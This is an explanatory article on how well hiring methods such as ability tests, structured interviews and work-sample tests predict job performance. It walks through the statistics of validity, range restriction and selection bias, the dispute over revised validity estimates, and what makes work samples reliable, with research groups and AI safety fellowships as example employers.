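# Work-sample tests, trial periods and other selection methods for research hiring

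## What does it mean for a selection method to predict job performance?

Personnel selection is the branch of work psychology that studies how employers choose among applicants. Its basic method is to record what an employer knew about people before hiring them, later measure how well they did the job, and check how closely the two records agree. Psychologists have studied interviews, ability tests, references and work samples this way for about a century. Research groups use the same tools to choose people, as do AI safety organisations and fellowships. Judging how well these tools predict performance requires a few statistical ideas.

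A research group with one post and 100 applicants cannot employ them all for a year and keep the best, so it gives everyone a test and hires the top scorer. The test score is the *predictor*, which is whatever the employer measures before hiring. The *criterion* is the later performance the group wants to forecast, and in most studies this is a supervisor's rating. The *selection ratio* is the share of applicants hired, here 1 in 100. The *validity* of the test is the correlation between predictor and criterion. It is 0 if the scores carry no information about performance and 1 if they predict it perfectly.

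### What a correlation means in practice

Suppose the test has a validity of .30, and that scores and performance are both normally distributed. Applicants who score one standard deviation above the mean will perform, on average, 0.30 standard deviations above the mean. Among applicants with the same score, the standard deviation of performance is still 95% of what it is in the whole pool.

Correlations are hard to picture, and a more intuitive measure asks how often the test gets a comparison right. Draw two applicants at random and back the one with the higher score. Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, derived the chance that this person is also the better performer:

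chance = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

Here r is the correlation and the arcsine is in radians. *CL*, a statistics handout from East Carolina University, illustrates the formula with Karl Pearson's data on the heights of fathers and sons, which correlate at .40. If Joe is taller than Sam, there is a 63% chance that Joe's son is taller than Sam's.

The table applies the formula to validities in the range that matters for hiring. The last column is for the top scorer in the earlier group of 100 applicants, who stands about 2.5 standard deviations above the average on the test. Multiplying 2.5 by the validity gives that person's expected performance, which the table converts into a rank among the 100.

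| Validity | Chance that the higher scorer of two is better | Expected performance of the top scorer among 100 |
|---|---|---|
| .00 | 50% | level with the 50th best |
| .30 | 60% | level with the 23rd best |
| .42 | 64% | level with the 15th best |
| .51 | 67% | level with the 10th best |

A test that correlates .30 with job performance gives the higher score to the weaker performer in two out of five pairs of applicants. If a group hires one applicant in 100, the same test still raises the expected hire from the middle of the pool to the top quarter, because the group uses only the extreme end of the scores. The pairwise figure also ignores how much worse the weaker performer is.

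Sometimes the criterion has only two values, such as whether someone passed probation or finished the programme. The usual measure is then the *AUC* ("area under the curve"), the chance that a randomly chosen person who succeeded scored higher than a randomly chosen person who failed. An AUC of .5 is no better than guessing. By East Carolina University's calculation, a random young American man is taller than a random young woman 92% of the time, so height distinguishes the sexes with an AUC of .92. A test's AUC is a little higher than its pairwise figure because it leaves out comparisons between two people who succeeded or two who failed. If "success" means performing above the median, a validity of .30 corresponds to an AUC of about .64.

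### The criterion problem

Most studies measure job performance by one supervisor's opinion, which can be wrong. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2018), a teaching text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), lists several things that distort these ratings, including how much the supervisor likes the employee and what the supervisor expected based on the employee's qualifications.

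Two supervisors who rate the same people agree only moderately. The correlation between their ratings is the *interrater reliability*, and for a long time the accepted average was .52, from *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (1996). About three quarters of the people in that analysis came from one large study. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) pooled 132 samples, weighted them so that the biggest could not dominate, and found .65. Agreement was lower for managers (.57) than for other staff (.68), and the paper advises against using any single average for all jobs. Agreement may well be at the low end of the range for research jobs. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cites an older analysis that found .60 for simple jobs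 and .48 for complex ones.

The 1996 analysis also found that one supervisor's ratings agree with each other more than two supervisors' ratings do. Part of that consistency is misleading, because a supervisor who thinks well of a researcher will tend to give high marks for rigour, originality and teamwork alike. Psychologists call this the *halo effect*. Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones (2005), in *Is there a general factor in ratings of job performance?*, estimated that halo inflates the correlations among one supervisor's scales by 33%. After they removed halo and other sources of error, a general factor still explained 60% of the variance, so people who are good at one part of a job do tend to be good at the rest. Because the scales overlap, five of them from one supervisor provide much less information than five independent measures would.

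Random error in the ratings drags the observed correlation down: even a perfect test could not predict one supervisor's whims. The standard remedy divides the observed correlation by the square root of the interrater reliability:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability)

An observed correlation of .25 is corrected to .31 if the reliability of the performance ratings is .65, and to .35 if it is .52. Less reliable ratings produce a larger correction, so Sackett and colleagues point out that a cautious analyst should use the higher of two reliability estimates. The correction is made only for error in the ratings, because an employer has to decide using the test score as it stands, including its measurement error.

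The formula corrects only for error that two raters do not share. If both supervisors overrate an employee because she is charming, their agreement counts as reliability and the bias remains in the ratings. If her charm also raised her interview score, the interview will appear to predict performance when it partly predicts how much supervisors like her.

### Range restriction

An employer checking its own test can see how the people it hired performed, but not how the people it rejected would have performed. The people it hired all scored well, so their scores are close together, and such small differences are unlikely to show up in performance. This narrowing is called *range restriction*. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* (Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe, 2017) traces warnings about this problem back to the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called it a "time-honoured fallacy"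 to judge an examination by how well it ranks the people who passed it.

The size of the effect depends on *u*, the standard deviation of scores in the selected group divided by the standard deviation in the whole pool. If r is the correlation in the pool, the correlation among the selected is

r' = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Suppose a programme admits only the top tenth of applicants on a test whose scores follow the bell curve. The scores of those admitted spread only 41% as widely as the scores of all applicants, so u is about .41. With a true correlation of .30, the top of the fraction is .30 × .41 = .123 and the bottom is √(.91 + .015), or about .96. The correlation among those admitted is therefore about .13. A test of quite respectable validity looks close to useless because the programme selected people on it, which narrowed the range of their scores.

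The formula works fairly well on real test scores. *Direct Selection*, a chapter of an open statistics textbook, uses data from people who took both the SAT and the ACT, the two main American college admissions tests. Their scores correlated at .66. Among those who scored above 1200 on the SAT, u was .51 and the correlation fell to .43, close to the .41 the formula gives.

Run backwards, the formula recovers the correlation in the pool from the one among the selected:

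r = r' / √(u² + r'²(1 − u²))

Correcting for range restriction assumes that performance rises in a straight line with the score, with equal scatter at every level, and that the employer chose on that score alone. It also needs the standard deviation of scores among all applicants, which many employers never record. *Operational validity* is the correlation after correcting for both unreliable performance ratings and range restriction. It estimates how well the predictor would forecast true performance across the whole applicant pool.

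### Why good qualities look opposed among the chosen

Few employers hire on a single score. If the research group adds a test score to a rating of past work and hires the people with the highest totals, anyone hired with a weak test score must have strong past work, and vice versa. The two scores will therefore tend to be negatively correlated among the people hired, even if they are unrelated among applicants. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, or collider bias.

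Zimmermann and colleagues simulated 1,000 applicants to show how strong the effect is. They gave each applicant two practically uncorrelated scores (.01) and admitted the top fifth based on the sum. Among those admitted, the two scores correlated at −.71. Selection also lowered the test's validity, because applicants admitted with low test scores had compensating strengths. The test correlated with later success at .57 in the full pool and at .37 among those admitted.

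Professional basketball has the same pattern. In *A 'compensatory selection' effect with standardized tests*, Huber, Cohen and Staub (2022) looked at 540 players in the 2018 NBA season, whose heights ranged from 5 feet 9 inches to 7 feet 3 inches. Height had no significant correlation with points scored or with a player's overall contribution to winning, even among players in the same position. Height still helps in basketball, but short men reach the league only if they are exceptional at nearly everything else, which offsets their lack of height.

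Huber and colleagues conclude from this that a correlation of zero among the people admitted is evidence in the test's favour. If selectors give weight to a worthless test, people admitted because of their scores on it will be weaker in other respects, so the test will correlate *negatively* with success among those admitted. In their simulations, rejecting just 5% of applicants was enough to produce a negative correlation. The reasoning is sound where selectors traded the test off against other predictors of success. It is less useful to a small organisation, because a correlation in a sample of 30 hires has a standard error of almost .2, so the true correlation could easily be modestly positive or negative when the observed one is zero.

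Huber and colleagues also wrote that they knew of no way to correct for the effect. That seems too pessimistic, because five years earlier Zimmermann and colleagues had tested two methods that use every score on file to estimate the missing outcomes of rejected applicants. In their simulations, both methods came within .03 of the true validity on average, even when only a tenth of applicants were accepted. However, the simulated selectors used only recorded scores. An employer that keeps rejected applicants' scores can attempt the same correction, but it will be somewhat less accurate if an unrecorded hunch influences the final decision. An AI safety fellowship that compares its application scores with the later careers of its own fellows faces both distortions.

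A recent dispute in *Science* is about whether a prominent review made this mistake. Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, reported that among the highest adult performers, the very best had tended to do less well early on. A hirer might take this as a reason to distrust early promise. Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), a Danish blog post, reproduces a reply by the critic Michel Nivard, who argues that early and adult performance can be positively correlated in the population but negatively correlated among the elite, purely because of how people enter the elite. *Studying the Best Can Mislead* argues more broadly that research on experts suffers from using samples selected for the success it is meant to explain.

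Nivard's explanation requires that early performance, as well as adult performance, helped people get into the elite group, for example because early stars got the places and the funding. Under the range restriction formula, selecting people on adult performance alone shrinks a positive correlation but cannot make it negative. The condition is plausible in sport and science, and where it holds, the negative slope is not evidence that early success is a disadvantage.

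### Predictive and concurrent studies

How much these distortions affect a published validity depends on whom the researchers tested. In a *predictive* study, they test people, usually applicants, and collect performance data later. In a *concurrent* study, they test current staff and compare the scores with those employees' performance data. Concurrent studies are quicker, and Sackett and colleagues estimate that they make up about 80% of the studies in the main reviews. They also differ from real hiring in ways that could matter, because employees with secure jobs have less reason than applicants to try hard on the test or to fake their answers.

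Range restriction works differently in the two designs. If an employer used the test to hire, a predictive study will find the scores of those hired squeezed together. Current staff in a concurrent study got their jobs by some other route, and that route narrows their scores on the new test only as far as the two are related. *Indirect Selection*, from the same textbook as the SAT example, gives the relation:

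u of the new test = √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

On the right-hand side, u is the narrowing of scores on the employer's original selection method, and ρ is the correlation between that method and the new test. If the employer selected the top tenth on its original method, u is .41. With a ρ of .5, which Sackett and colleagues consider roughly the high end for correlations between two different kinds of measure, scores on the new test keep 89% of their spread. At .7 they keep 77%, and the loss starts to matter. Researchers still disagree about how far reviewers should correct concurrent studies, and this dispute has changed the ranking of the standard methods.

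The cleanest design would be to hire every applicant and then measure how well they perform. Zimmermann and colleagues describe a study of learner drivers that came close, in which those who had failed the theory test still took the practical test for the research. Few employers will hire people they expect to fail. Sackett and colleagues suggest an easier step, which is to test current staff and also give the test to a round of applicants without using their scores to choose among them. The applicants' scores provide the standard deviation of the applicant pool, which is needed to correct for range restriction.

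## How well do interviews, ability tests and other standard methods predict performance?

For more than twenty years, most answers to this question traced back to one table in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998). The paper reviewed 85 years of research on 19 ways of choosing employees and gave a validity for each, drawn from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Tests of *general mental ability* (GMA), the broad reasoning ability that cognitive tests measure, had a validity of .51. Work-sample tests had a slightly higher validity of .54, but they cost more and suit only applicants who already know the job. Schmidt and Hunter therefore treated an ability test as the foundation of a hiring process and judged the other methods by what they added to it.

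In 2022, Sackett and colleagues re-estimated the validities and found that most were lower than previously estimated. The table shows both sets of figures. Validity also varies between settings, so the last column gives a low-end value for each method, which Sackett and colleagues estimate the method's validity exceeds in nine out of ten settings.

| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Low end, 2022 |
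|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 | .18 |
| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 | .23 |
| Biodata, empirically scored | .35 | .38 | .26 |
| Work-sample test | .54 | .33 | .21 |
| GMA test | .51 | .31 | .13 |
| Integrity test | .41 | .31 | .05 |
| Assessment centre | .37 | .29 | .17 |
| Situational judgement test (knowledge) | – | .26 | .13 |
| Vocational interests | .10 | .24 | −.08 |
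| Conscientiousness questionnaire | .31 | .21 | .02 |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 | −.01 |
| Years of experience | .18 | .07 | −.07 |

*Biodata* are questionnaires about a person's life and work history. Empirical scoring gives weight to the answers that went with good performance among earlier employees. A *situational judgement test* describes a problem at work and asks for the best response. An *assessment centre* is a series of simulated work exercises, which employers mostly use for managers. Schmidt and Hunter also gave figures for reference checks (.26), years of education (.10) and handwriting analysis (.02), which Sackett and colleagues did not update.

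On the newer figures, the best methods are those an employer designs around a particular job. Assessment centres are in this top group, because Sackett and colleagues later raised the estimate for them to .33 to allow for poor agreement between people who rate managers. A small research group cannot use every method near the top of the list. Empirical biodata needs a large sample of past employees to work out the scoring, and a job knowledge test makes sense only if applicants should know the material before they start.

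Validity also varies a lot around these averages. Structured interviews have a mean validity of .42, but the middle 80% of settings range from .18 to .66. Some of this variation is probably due to how well the interviews are written, since every employer writes its own and some take more care than others. A group that writes its own questions should not assume that its interview will reach .42.

### Why the estimates fell

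Most studies do not report the spread of scores among applicants, which is needed to correct for range restriction. Reviewers used to calculate the average narrowing of scores from the few studies that reported the applicant spread, then apply it to every study they reviewed.

Sackett and colleagues argued that those few studies were unrepresentative. They were predictive studies, and in many of them the employer had used the test to hire. Most of the pool consisted of concurrent studies, in which the range of scores usually narrows far less, so a correction that suited the predictive studies was much too large for the concurrent ones.

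Suppose that five studies each find a correlation of .30 after correcting for unreliable ratings. In one, the employer hired on the test, and the ratio of the spread of scores among staff to the spread among applicants (u) is .60. In the other four, u is .95. If a reviewer corrects all five studies using a u of .60, the estimated validity is .46. If the reviewer corrects each study using its own u, the average is .34.

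Reviewers seldom know how much less scores vary among the employees in a concurrent study than among applicants (the ratio u). Where Sackett and colleagues could not estimate this soundly, they made no correction for range restriction, because they judged a small underestimate better than a large overestimate. One referee for the journal asked them, "Why didn't you publish this 40 years ago?" Practitioners said they were relieved, because their own validation studies had never matched the earlier published figures.

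This argument doesn't explain every change in the table. The work-sample figure fell because of newer studies. The two GMA figures also cover different jobs. Schmidt and Hunter's .51 was for jobs of medium complexity, in a set of estimates that ranged from .23 for unskilled work to .58 for professional and managerial work. The .31 is an average over jobs of all kinds. Research is complex work, so this average probably understates how well ability tests predict research performance.

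### The dispute over ability tests

The new GMA figure drew the most objections. Oh, Le and Roth described how concurrent studies can suffer serious range restriction, for example when a highly selective employer has hired on something closely related to the test. Kulikowski, in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, added that employers have long regarded ability as one of the best predictors, so many of the staff in these studies may have been hired partly through similar tests. Sackett and his co-authors replied to Oh, Le and Roth in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* that they favour correction wherever the necessary information exists. They doubt that such extreme conditions were typical of the studies in the reviews.

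Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, replied that the information exists for ability tests. About 88% of the studies behind the .31 used one test, the US Employment Service's General Aptitude Test Battery, and its manual gives the spread of scores in every sample. John Hunter had compared those spreads with the spread across the whole workforce and got a u of .67. Ones and Viswesvaran argued that Sackett and colleagues had rejected a measurement because they found it implausible.

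Sackett, Berry and colleagues responded in *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*. Hunter had no applicants' scores, so he used pooled scores from employees in all jobs instead. That overstates the spread of applicants' scores, because people who apply for the same job resemble each other more than workers in general do. The difference is about 10% on average, a figure that Ones and Viswesvaran accept. Sackett and colleagues repeated Hunter's calculation on a newer set of studies of the same test, with about 38,000 people, and made the 10% adjustment. They found that the spread was only 6% larger among applicants than among employees (u = .94). They also cited Salgado and Moscoso's (2019) reanalysis of the older studies, which found a u of .77, or .86 after the adjustment.

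Most of the disagreement about GMA is therefore about the size of u. The table shows how much the estimate depends on u by correcting the .31 with each side's figures. The simple formula applies when the employer hired on the test itself. The critics prefer a formula for employers that hired on other grounds. Such hiring narrows the range of ability but not the random measurement error in test scores, so the range of ability shrinks more than the range of scores. The last column assumes the test has a reliability of .80.

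| Source of u | u | Validity, simple formula | Validity, critics' formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| No range restriction | 1.00 | .31 | .31 |
| Newer data, adjusted | .94 | .33 | .34 |
| Salgado and Moscoso, adjusted | .86 | .35 | .38 |
| Hunter, adjusted | .74 | .40 | .48 |
| Hunter, unadjusted | .67 | .44 | .57 |

The last row is hard to defend once both sides accept the 10% adjustment. The first row is too low, because even the newer data show some range restriction. A validity in the high .30s seems the most reasonable estimate from these older studies, with higher values for complex jobs.

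Direct comparisons of study designs support the same conclusion. Critics had cited a 1984 meta-analysis by Schmitt and colleagues as evidence that predictive and concurrent studies give similar results, but Sackett and colleagues pointed out that the critics had quoted only half a sentence. For ability tests, the meta-analysis found an observed validity of .34 in concurrent studies, .30 in predictive studies where the employer had not used the test to hire, and .26 in predictive studies where it had. Sackett and colleagues' argument implies this order, and a u of .75 would produce about the same fall from .34 to .26.

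Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, objected to the whole ranking. If a reviewer corrects only some methods for range restriction, the order partly reflects which ones were corrected. The ranking also mixes constructs, such as mental ability, with methods, such as interviews. Because an interview can measure mental ability, it is unclear what it means for interviews to "beat" ability. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025), in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*, answered that they had only used "conservative estimation" to mean declining to correct without good information, and that most of the complaints were about other choices. Both of Bobko and colleagues' objections still seem to me fair reasons not to read much into small gaps in the table. The argument continues, and Kulikowski, Cucina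 and colleagues (2025), in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*, brought several of the critics together in support of continued testing.

### Ability tests in this century

The data behind both the .51 and the .31 are at least 50 years old. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance*, a meta-analysis that Sackett co-wrote, pooled 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people. The average observed validity was .16, or .22 after correcting for unreliable ratings and, in the predictive studies only, for range restriction. With a validity of .22, the higher scorer of two applicants performs better 57% of the time, compared with 67% for .51.

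Ones and Viswesvaran saw an early version of the analysis by Sackett and colleagues and suspected that its sample was biased. They reasoned that because most psychologists regarded the value of ability tests as settled by 2000, later studies might come disproportionately from people promoting newer tests. Sackett and colleagues checked and found that the validity of ability tests did not differ between studies that reported a newer test improving on prediction from general mental ability (GMA) alone, studies that reported no such gain and studies that did not address the question. Unpublished studies from consultants gave similar results.

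The lower figure does not depend on their view of range restriction. Applying Hunter's unadjusted u of .67 to the .22 gives .32 with the simple formula and about .43 with the critics' formula. Both results are too high, because the .22 already includes some correction. Ability tests seem to predict supervisors' ratings less well than they did in the studies that established the tests' reputation.

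Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, offer an explanation under which both sides could be partly right. They analysed 649 validity estimates for general mental ability (GMA) tests from four periods and found a steep decline, with corrected correlations ranging from about .65 down to about .16. They attribute the decline to education. Employers now ask for degrees, which are related to ability, so the people who apply for a given job differ less in ability. If they are right, an ability test should distinguish less well among a research group's applicants, when nearly all have advanced degrees, than among the general public.

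How well ability tests predict performance also depends on how performance is measured. Cucina and Hayes, in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, cite US Army data in which GMA correlated .65 with soldiers' task proficiency but only .15 with a general factor in ratings by supervisors and peers. Sackett and colleagues agree that ability may predict technical skill and learning better than overall ratings. They add that a soldier performing a task in front of an examiner is probably trying hard, whereas a rating covers months of ordinary effort. A group that mainly wants people who can learn a new field quickly has more reason to use an ability test than one would infer from the .22.

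Several conclusions hold whichever corrections are right. In both the 1998 and the 2022 figures, structured interviews predict performance better than unstructured ones, and years of experience predict little. Structured interviews, job knowledge tests and work samples are among the better methods in both sets. It is still unclear whether ability tests predict better than structured interviews in the older data, but the recent studies favour the interviews.

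### What structure adds to an interview

In an unstructured interview, the interviewer asks whatever seems interesting and forms an overall impression. In a structured interview, the employer works out what the job demands, writes questions about those demands, and asks every applicant the same ones. The questions may ask about past behaviour ("tell me about a time when...") or a hypothetical problem. The interviewer scores each answer separately against written descriptions of weak and strong answers, then adds up the scores.

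A research group might ask each applicant to describe a time they relied on a result that turned out to be wrong. A scoring guide could reserve the top mark for applicants who explain how they found the error, what else they rechecked and how they work differently now. Without the guide, one interviewer might reward an applicant for being open about the mistake while another marks them down for making it.

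Common questions make the answers comparable, and separate scoring lets errors cancel out. Suppose that the score on any one answer correlates .20 with later performance, and that the scores on any two answers correlate .25 with each other. The validity of the total over k questions is then

validity = .20k / √(k + .25k(k − 1))

This gives a validity of .28 for three questions and .33 for six. But suppose the interviewer's first impression of each applicant influences all six marks, so that the scores correlate at .80. The total then has a validity of only .22, hardly better than a single question.

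In Schmidt and Hunter's figures, adding a structured interview to an ability test raised validity from .51 to .63, but adding an unstructured one raised it only to .55. Unstructured interviews also correlated more strongly with ability (.38, against .30 for structured ones), so informal interviewers seem to have been partly judging ability, which a test measures more directly. On the 2022 estimates, the validity of an unstructured interview is about zero or negative in one setting out of ten.

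There is less evidence for structured interviews than for ability tests. Schmidt and Hunter counted 89 validity studies of structured interviews, compared with thousands for tests of general mental ability. Interviews may also predict performance less well than they appear to, especially where the manager who conducts the interview later rates the employee.

### How much of a rating could any test predict?

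In *Selection tests work better than we think they do*, Foster, Steel and colleagues (2024) argue that low validities reflect the limits of performance ratings more than those of the tests. They estimate that only about 25% of the variance in ratings comes from the person rated. The rest comes from factors such as the rater's leniency and how well the two get on, which no test taken before hiring could predict. A test that correlates .20 with ratings therefore explains 4% of their total variance but 16% of the predictable part. They calculate that an ability test, an interview, an emotional intelligence measure and a personality questionnaire together explain 16.4% of the variance in ratings, or about 66% of the predictable part, and conclude that new tests have little room to improve on this.

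Oh and Le, in *Operational validity/correlation coefficients are still valid for evaluating selection procedure effectiveness*, showed that Foster and colleagues' method is the ordinary correction for unreliable ratings in another form. The ordinary correction divides a correlation of .30 by the square root of the ratings' reliability. If that reliability is .25, the result is .60, which squares to 36%. Foster and colleagues get the same 36% by squaring .30 and multiplying by four. But a reliability of .25 is unusually low, since meta-analyses put it between .50 and .60. By the same arithmetic, a test with an observed validity of .60 would explain an impossible 144% of the predictable variance.

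The method also assumes that tests predict none of the other 75%. Ozkum's *Do selection tests "really" work better than we think they do?* simulated 1,000 employees without that assumption, and the same tests explained only 9.8% of the variance due to the person rated. That figure is probably too low, because Ozkum generated the test scores from the overall rating, which ties them to both the rater's quirks and the employee's performance. With a more standard reliability of .60, Foster and colleagues' four tools explain about 27% of the predictable variance, equivalent to a validity of .52, which leaves plenty of room for better tests.

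### Combining methods

A second method helps most if it predicts performance well and overlaps little with the first. For two predictors with validities r₁ and r₂ that correlate with each other at c, the validity of the best weighted combination is

R = √[(r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂c) / (1 − c²)]

In Schmidt and Hunter's figures, an ability test and a structured interview each have a validity of .51 and correlate at .30, which gives a combined validity (R) of .63. With the 2022 validities and the same correlation between them, R is .46, only slightly above the .42 for the interview alone. If the ability test's validity is .22, R is .43. Schmidt and Hunter's best pairing was an ability test with an integrity test, at .65, because the two were uncorrelated.

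Combining more methods makes up for most of the validity lost in the revisions. Sackett and colleagues took five common methods (ability tests, conscientiousness questionnaires, biodata, structured interviews and integrity tests) and computed the validity of every combination. The average was .51 using the older values and .47 using the new ones. With situational judgement tests added, all six methods together had a validity of .66 using the old values and .61 using the new. Few employers would use all six, and a small organisation could not estimate the best weights from its own hires.

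### Group differences and the cost of dropping ability tests

In the United States, Black applicants score on average 0.79 standard deviations below White applicants on GMA tests. The gap is 0.67 on work samples, 0.23 in structured interviews and 0.10 on integrity tests. Employers who care about both performance and diversity have long faced a trade-off, because GMA tests have the largest gap but were thought to be among the most valid.

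Such gaps have large effects when an employer is selective. Suppose scores follow the bell curve with equal spread in both groups, and 10% of White applicants pass the cut-off. With a gap of 0.79, about 2% of Black applicants pass, and the ratio of their pass rate to that of White applicants is .19. With the structured interview's gap of 0.23, the ratio is .65. In the United States, a ratio below .80 is a common benchmark for *adverse impact*, which means that a hiring process admits one group at a much lower rate than another. At this level of selectivity, the gap would have to be about 0.12 or smaller for the ratio to reach .80.

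Under the old validity estimates, removing the ability test from the set of six methods lowered their combined validity from .66 to .46. Under the new ones, combined validity falls only from .61 to .56. *Insights From an Updated Personnel Selection Meta-Analytic Matrix* (2024), a fuller analysis, found that leaving out ability tests generally lowers validity little or not at all and substantially reduces adverse impact. Employers still have to give up some validity to reach an adverse impact ratio of .80, because other methods also show score gaps between groups.

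These results assume that the revised validity estimate for general mental ability (GMA) tests is correct. If the true validity is nearer the .40 or .48 that the critics' evidence supports, dropping the test reduces predictive validity by more. Cucina and Hayes also point out that other methods, especially job knowledge tests, partly measure mental ability, so an employer that drops the ability test may still select for ability indirectly. A separate ability test probably adds little validity for a research group that already uses a structured interview and a test of relevant knowledge.

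## How well do work-sample tests predict, and what makes one informative?

A work-sample test gives applicants a piece of the job to do and scores the result against a standard. A research group might give every applicant the same messy dataset and the same question about it, allow two hours, and mark the analysis. The method is appealing because the employer has to assume only that people who do the task well now will do similar tasks well later. An ability test, by contrast, helps only if the employer is right about which abilities the job needs.

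In 1968, Wernimont and Campbell complained that psychologists used tests "as signs, or indicators of predispositions to behave in certain ways" when they could have used samples of the behaviour itself (quoted in Smith, 1991, *Work Samples as Measures of Performance*). They advised employers to look first for examples of the required behaviour in an applicant's past work, and to set a test only if there were none.

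A test that closely resembles the job can still predict performance poorly. Smith describes a 1972 study of maintenance mechanics at a food company, who did four tasks such as repairing a gearbox. Their scores correlated with supervisors' ratings of their work, while none of the paper-and-pencil tests had a significant correlation. But in a 1971 study, sewing machine operators did three tasks almost identical to parts of their job, and all three correlations with piece-rate earnings were between -.08 and .08. Smith suspects that earnings were a poor measure of performance. A short timed exercise may also reveal little about how fast someone sews all day.

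### Why the estimate fell from .54 to .33

The .54 in Schmidt and Hunter's table goes back to a 1984 meta-analysis that left no record of the studies it used, and behind that to a 1974 review by Asher and Sciarrino. Roth, Bobko and McFarland (2005), in *A meta-analysis of work sample test validity*, re-examined this literature and found three problems with the 1974 review:

- It counted some job knowledge tests and situational judgement tests as work samples.
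- Many of its correlations came from studies that compared only the top third and the bottom third of people and left out the middle. This is range restriction in reverse. Without the middle third, scores spread about 21% more widely, and a true correlation of .33 appears as .39.
- In some studies, the person who rated job performance had also run the work-sample test or knew the scores. Six correlations of this kind averaged .69.

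Roth and colleagues excluded such data and pooled 54 studies. The average observed validity was .26, or .33 after correcting for unreliable performance measures. The corrected average was .40 for studies published up to 1982 and .31 for later ones, so without the faulty data, even the older studies average well below .54.

All but one of the 54 studies tested current staff, so there is almost no direct evidence about applicants. The validity of .33 is also not corrected for range restriction. If the spread of scores among staff were 90% of the spread among applicants, the corrected validity would be about .36.

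The best available evidence doesn't clearly show that research jobs are harder to sample than most. Roth and colleagues sorted jobs into five levels of complexity, with scientists at the top, and found no clear trend in the validity of work-sample tests. HR-Guide's *Personnel Selection*, a website for practitioners, warns that the tests predict less well where tasks take days or weeks. That is plausible, so research jobs might still be harder to sample.

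They also found that work-sample scores correlate with general mental ability (GMA) scores at .32, and perhaps at .48 without range restriction. This overlap limits how much a group gains by using both. In Schmidt and Hunter's figures, adding a work sample to a GMA test raised validity from .51 to .63. With the 2022 validities of .31 for GMA tests and .33 for work samples, the combined validity is .39 if the scores correlate at .32, and .37 if they correlate at .48.

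### Applicants who already know the job

Work-sample tests may predict performance partly because they measure experience. A programmer who has used a software library for two years will usually beat a more talented one who first saw it this morning. Asher and Sciarrino suggested that the tests may identify people with more experience but not necessarily more aptitude. This matters much more to a group that expects its researchers to develop over several years than to an employer who needs the work done next month. QIC-WD's *Work Sample Tests* (2020), a research summary for child welfare agencies, advises employers not to test anything that new staff will learn on the job.

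A *trainability test* reduces the advantage of experience. An instructor teaches every applicant the same task, and each applicant then does it unaided. A 1979 review that Smith describes found 24 correlations for such tests. Of these, 20 were significant and 10 were above .50, but most of the correlations were with success in training rather than on the job. A research group could do something similar by giving applicants an unfamiliar method, an hour to learn it and a problem to solve with it.

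One Navy study suggests that these predictions fade. Siegel and Bergman (1975) took 99 recruits who had failed the written test for machinist's mate school, taught them six short pieces of the job, and scored how well they learned. After nine months, the scores predicted three of seven measures of performance. After 18 months they predicted none, while the written test predicted six. Siegel and Bergman proposed that specific skills help people get started and general ability matters more later. Only 54 recruits were available at the first follow-up and 34 at the second, and critics found several faults in the statistics. But Siegel's larger 1983 study, which used commanding officers' ratings, again found better prediction at nine months than at 18.

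### Best effort and ordinary effort

An applicant taking a test knows that someone will judge the result, has been told to do well, and has to concentrate for only a few hours. Psychologists call performance under these conditions *maximum performance*. *Typical performance* is what people achieve over months of ordinary work, when they decide for themselves how hard to try and whether to keep going. Employers are paying for typical performance, but a work sample measures something close to maximum performance.

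Klehe and Anderson, in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, tested whether motivation differs between typical and maximum performance. They had 138 people look up product prices on two retailers' websites for an hour and a half. Eight others found the task so tedious that they quit and forfeited their reward. Under maximum-performance conditions, people tried harder, and how well they did was related less to differences in effort and more to differences in knowledge and skill.

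*The Relationship Between Typical and Maximum Performance* (2012), a meta-analysis, found that the two are only moderately correlated, at .42. If a work sample measured maximum performance perfectly and nothing else, it would therefore predict typical performance at .42, not far above the .33 that Roth and colleagues found. The difference between typical and maximum performance could explain much of why work samples don't predict better, and a better test of the same kind would not remove it. Ability is more closely related to maximum performance. *Person—Situation Predictors of Maximum and Typical Performance* (2007), a study of 96 programmers and 181 cash vault employees, found that general mental ability was related to maximum but not typical performance.

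A short test also cannot show whether a researcher will persist with a project through four months of failed experiments. And because the employer normally sets the problem, the test doesn't show how well a candidate chooses problems, which is much of a senior researcher's value. MATS, an AI safety fellowship, has tried to test that skill separately.

### More tasks before more graders

Some work samples are much more informative than others. One reason is that they differ in *reliability*, the correlation between people's scores on two equivalent versions of a test. The National Research Council's *Evaluating the Quality of Performance Measures* (1991) gives unusually detailed figures from the US military. Two examiners watched 26 Navy machinist's mates do 11 tasks in a ship's engine room. Each task had 12 to 49 steps, and the examiners marked every step as done correctly or not.

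The examiners' total scores correlated at about .99, but the reliability of a single task was only .19, because someone who was good at reading gauges could be poor at handling an emergency. In the council's figures, reliability is .716 with one examiner and 11 tasks. Adding a second examiner raises it to .722, while doubling the number of tasks raises it to .83.

*Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993) found the same pattern in school science and mathematics, including written answers marked on a six-point scale. Trained graders agreed well, but children's results varied from task to task. *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments* points out that some of that variation could be due to the day and not the task, since people usually do all the tasks in one sitting. The task seems to have mattered more in the Marine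 Corps, where infantrymen's scores correlated at about .90 when they repeated the same test and at .78 when they took a different version.

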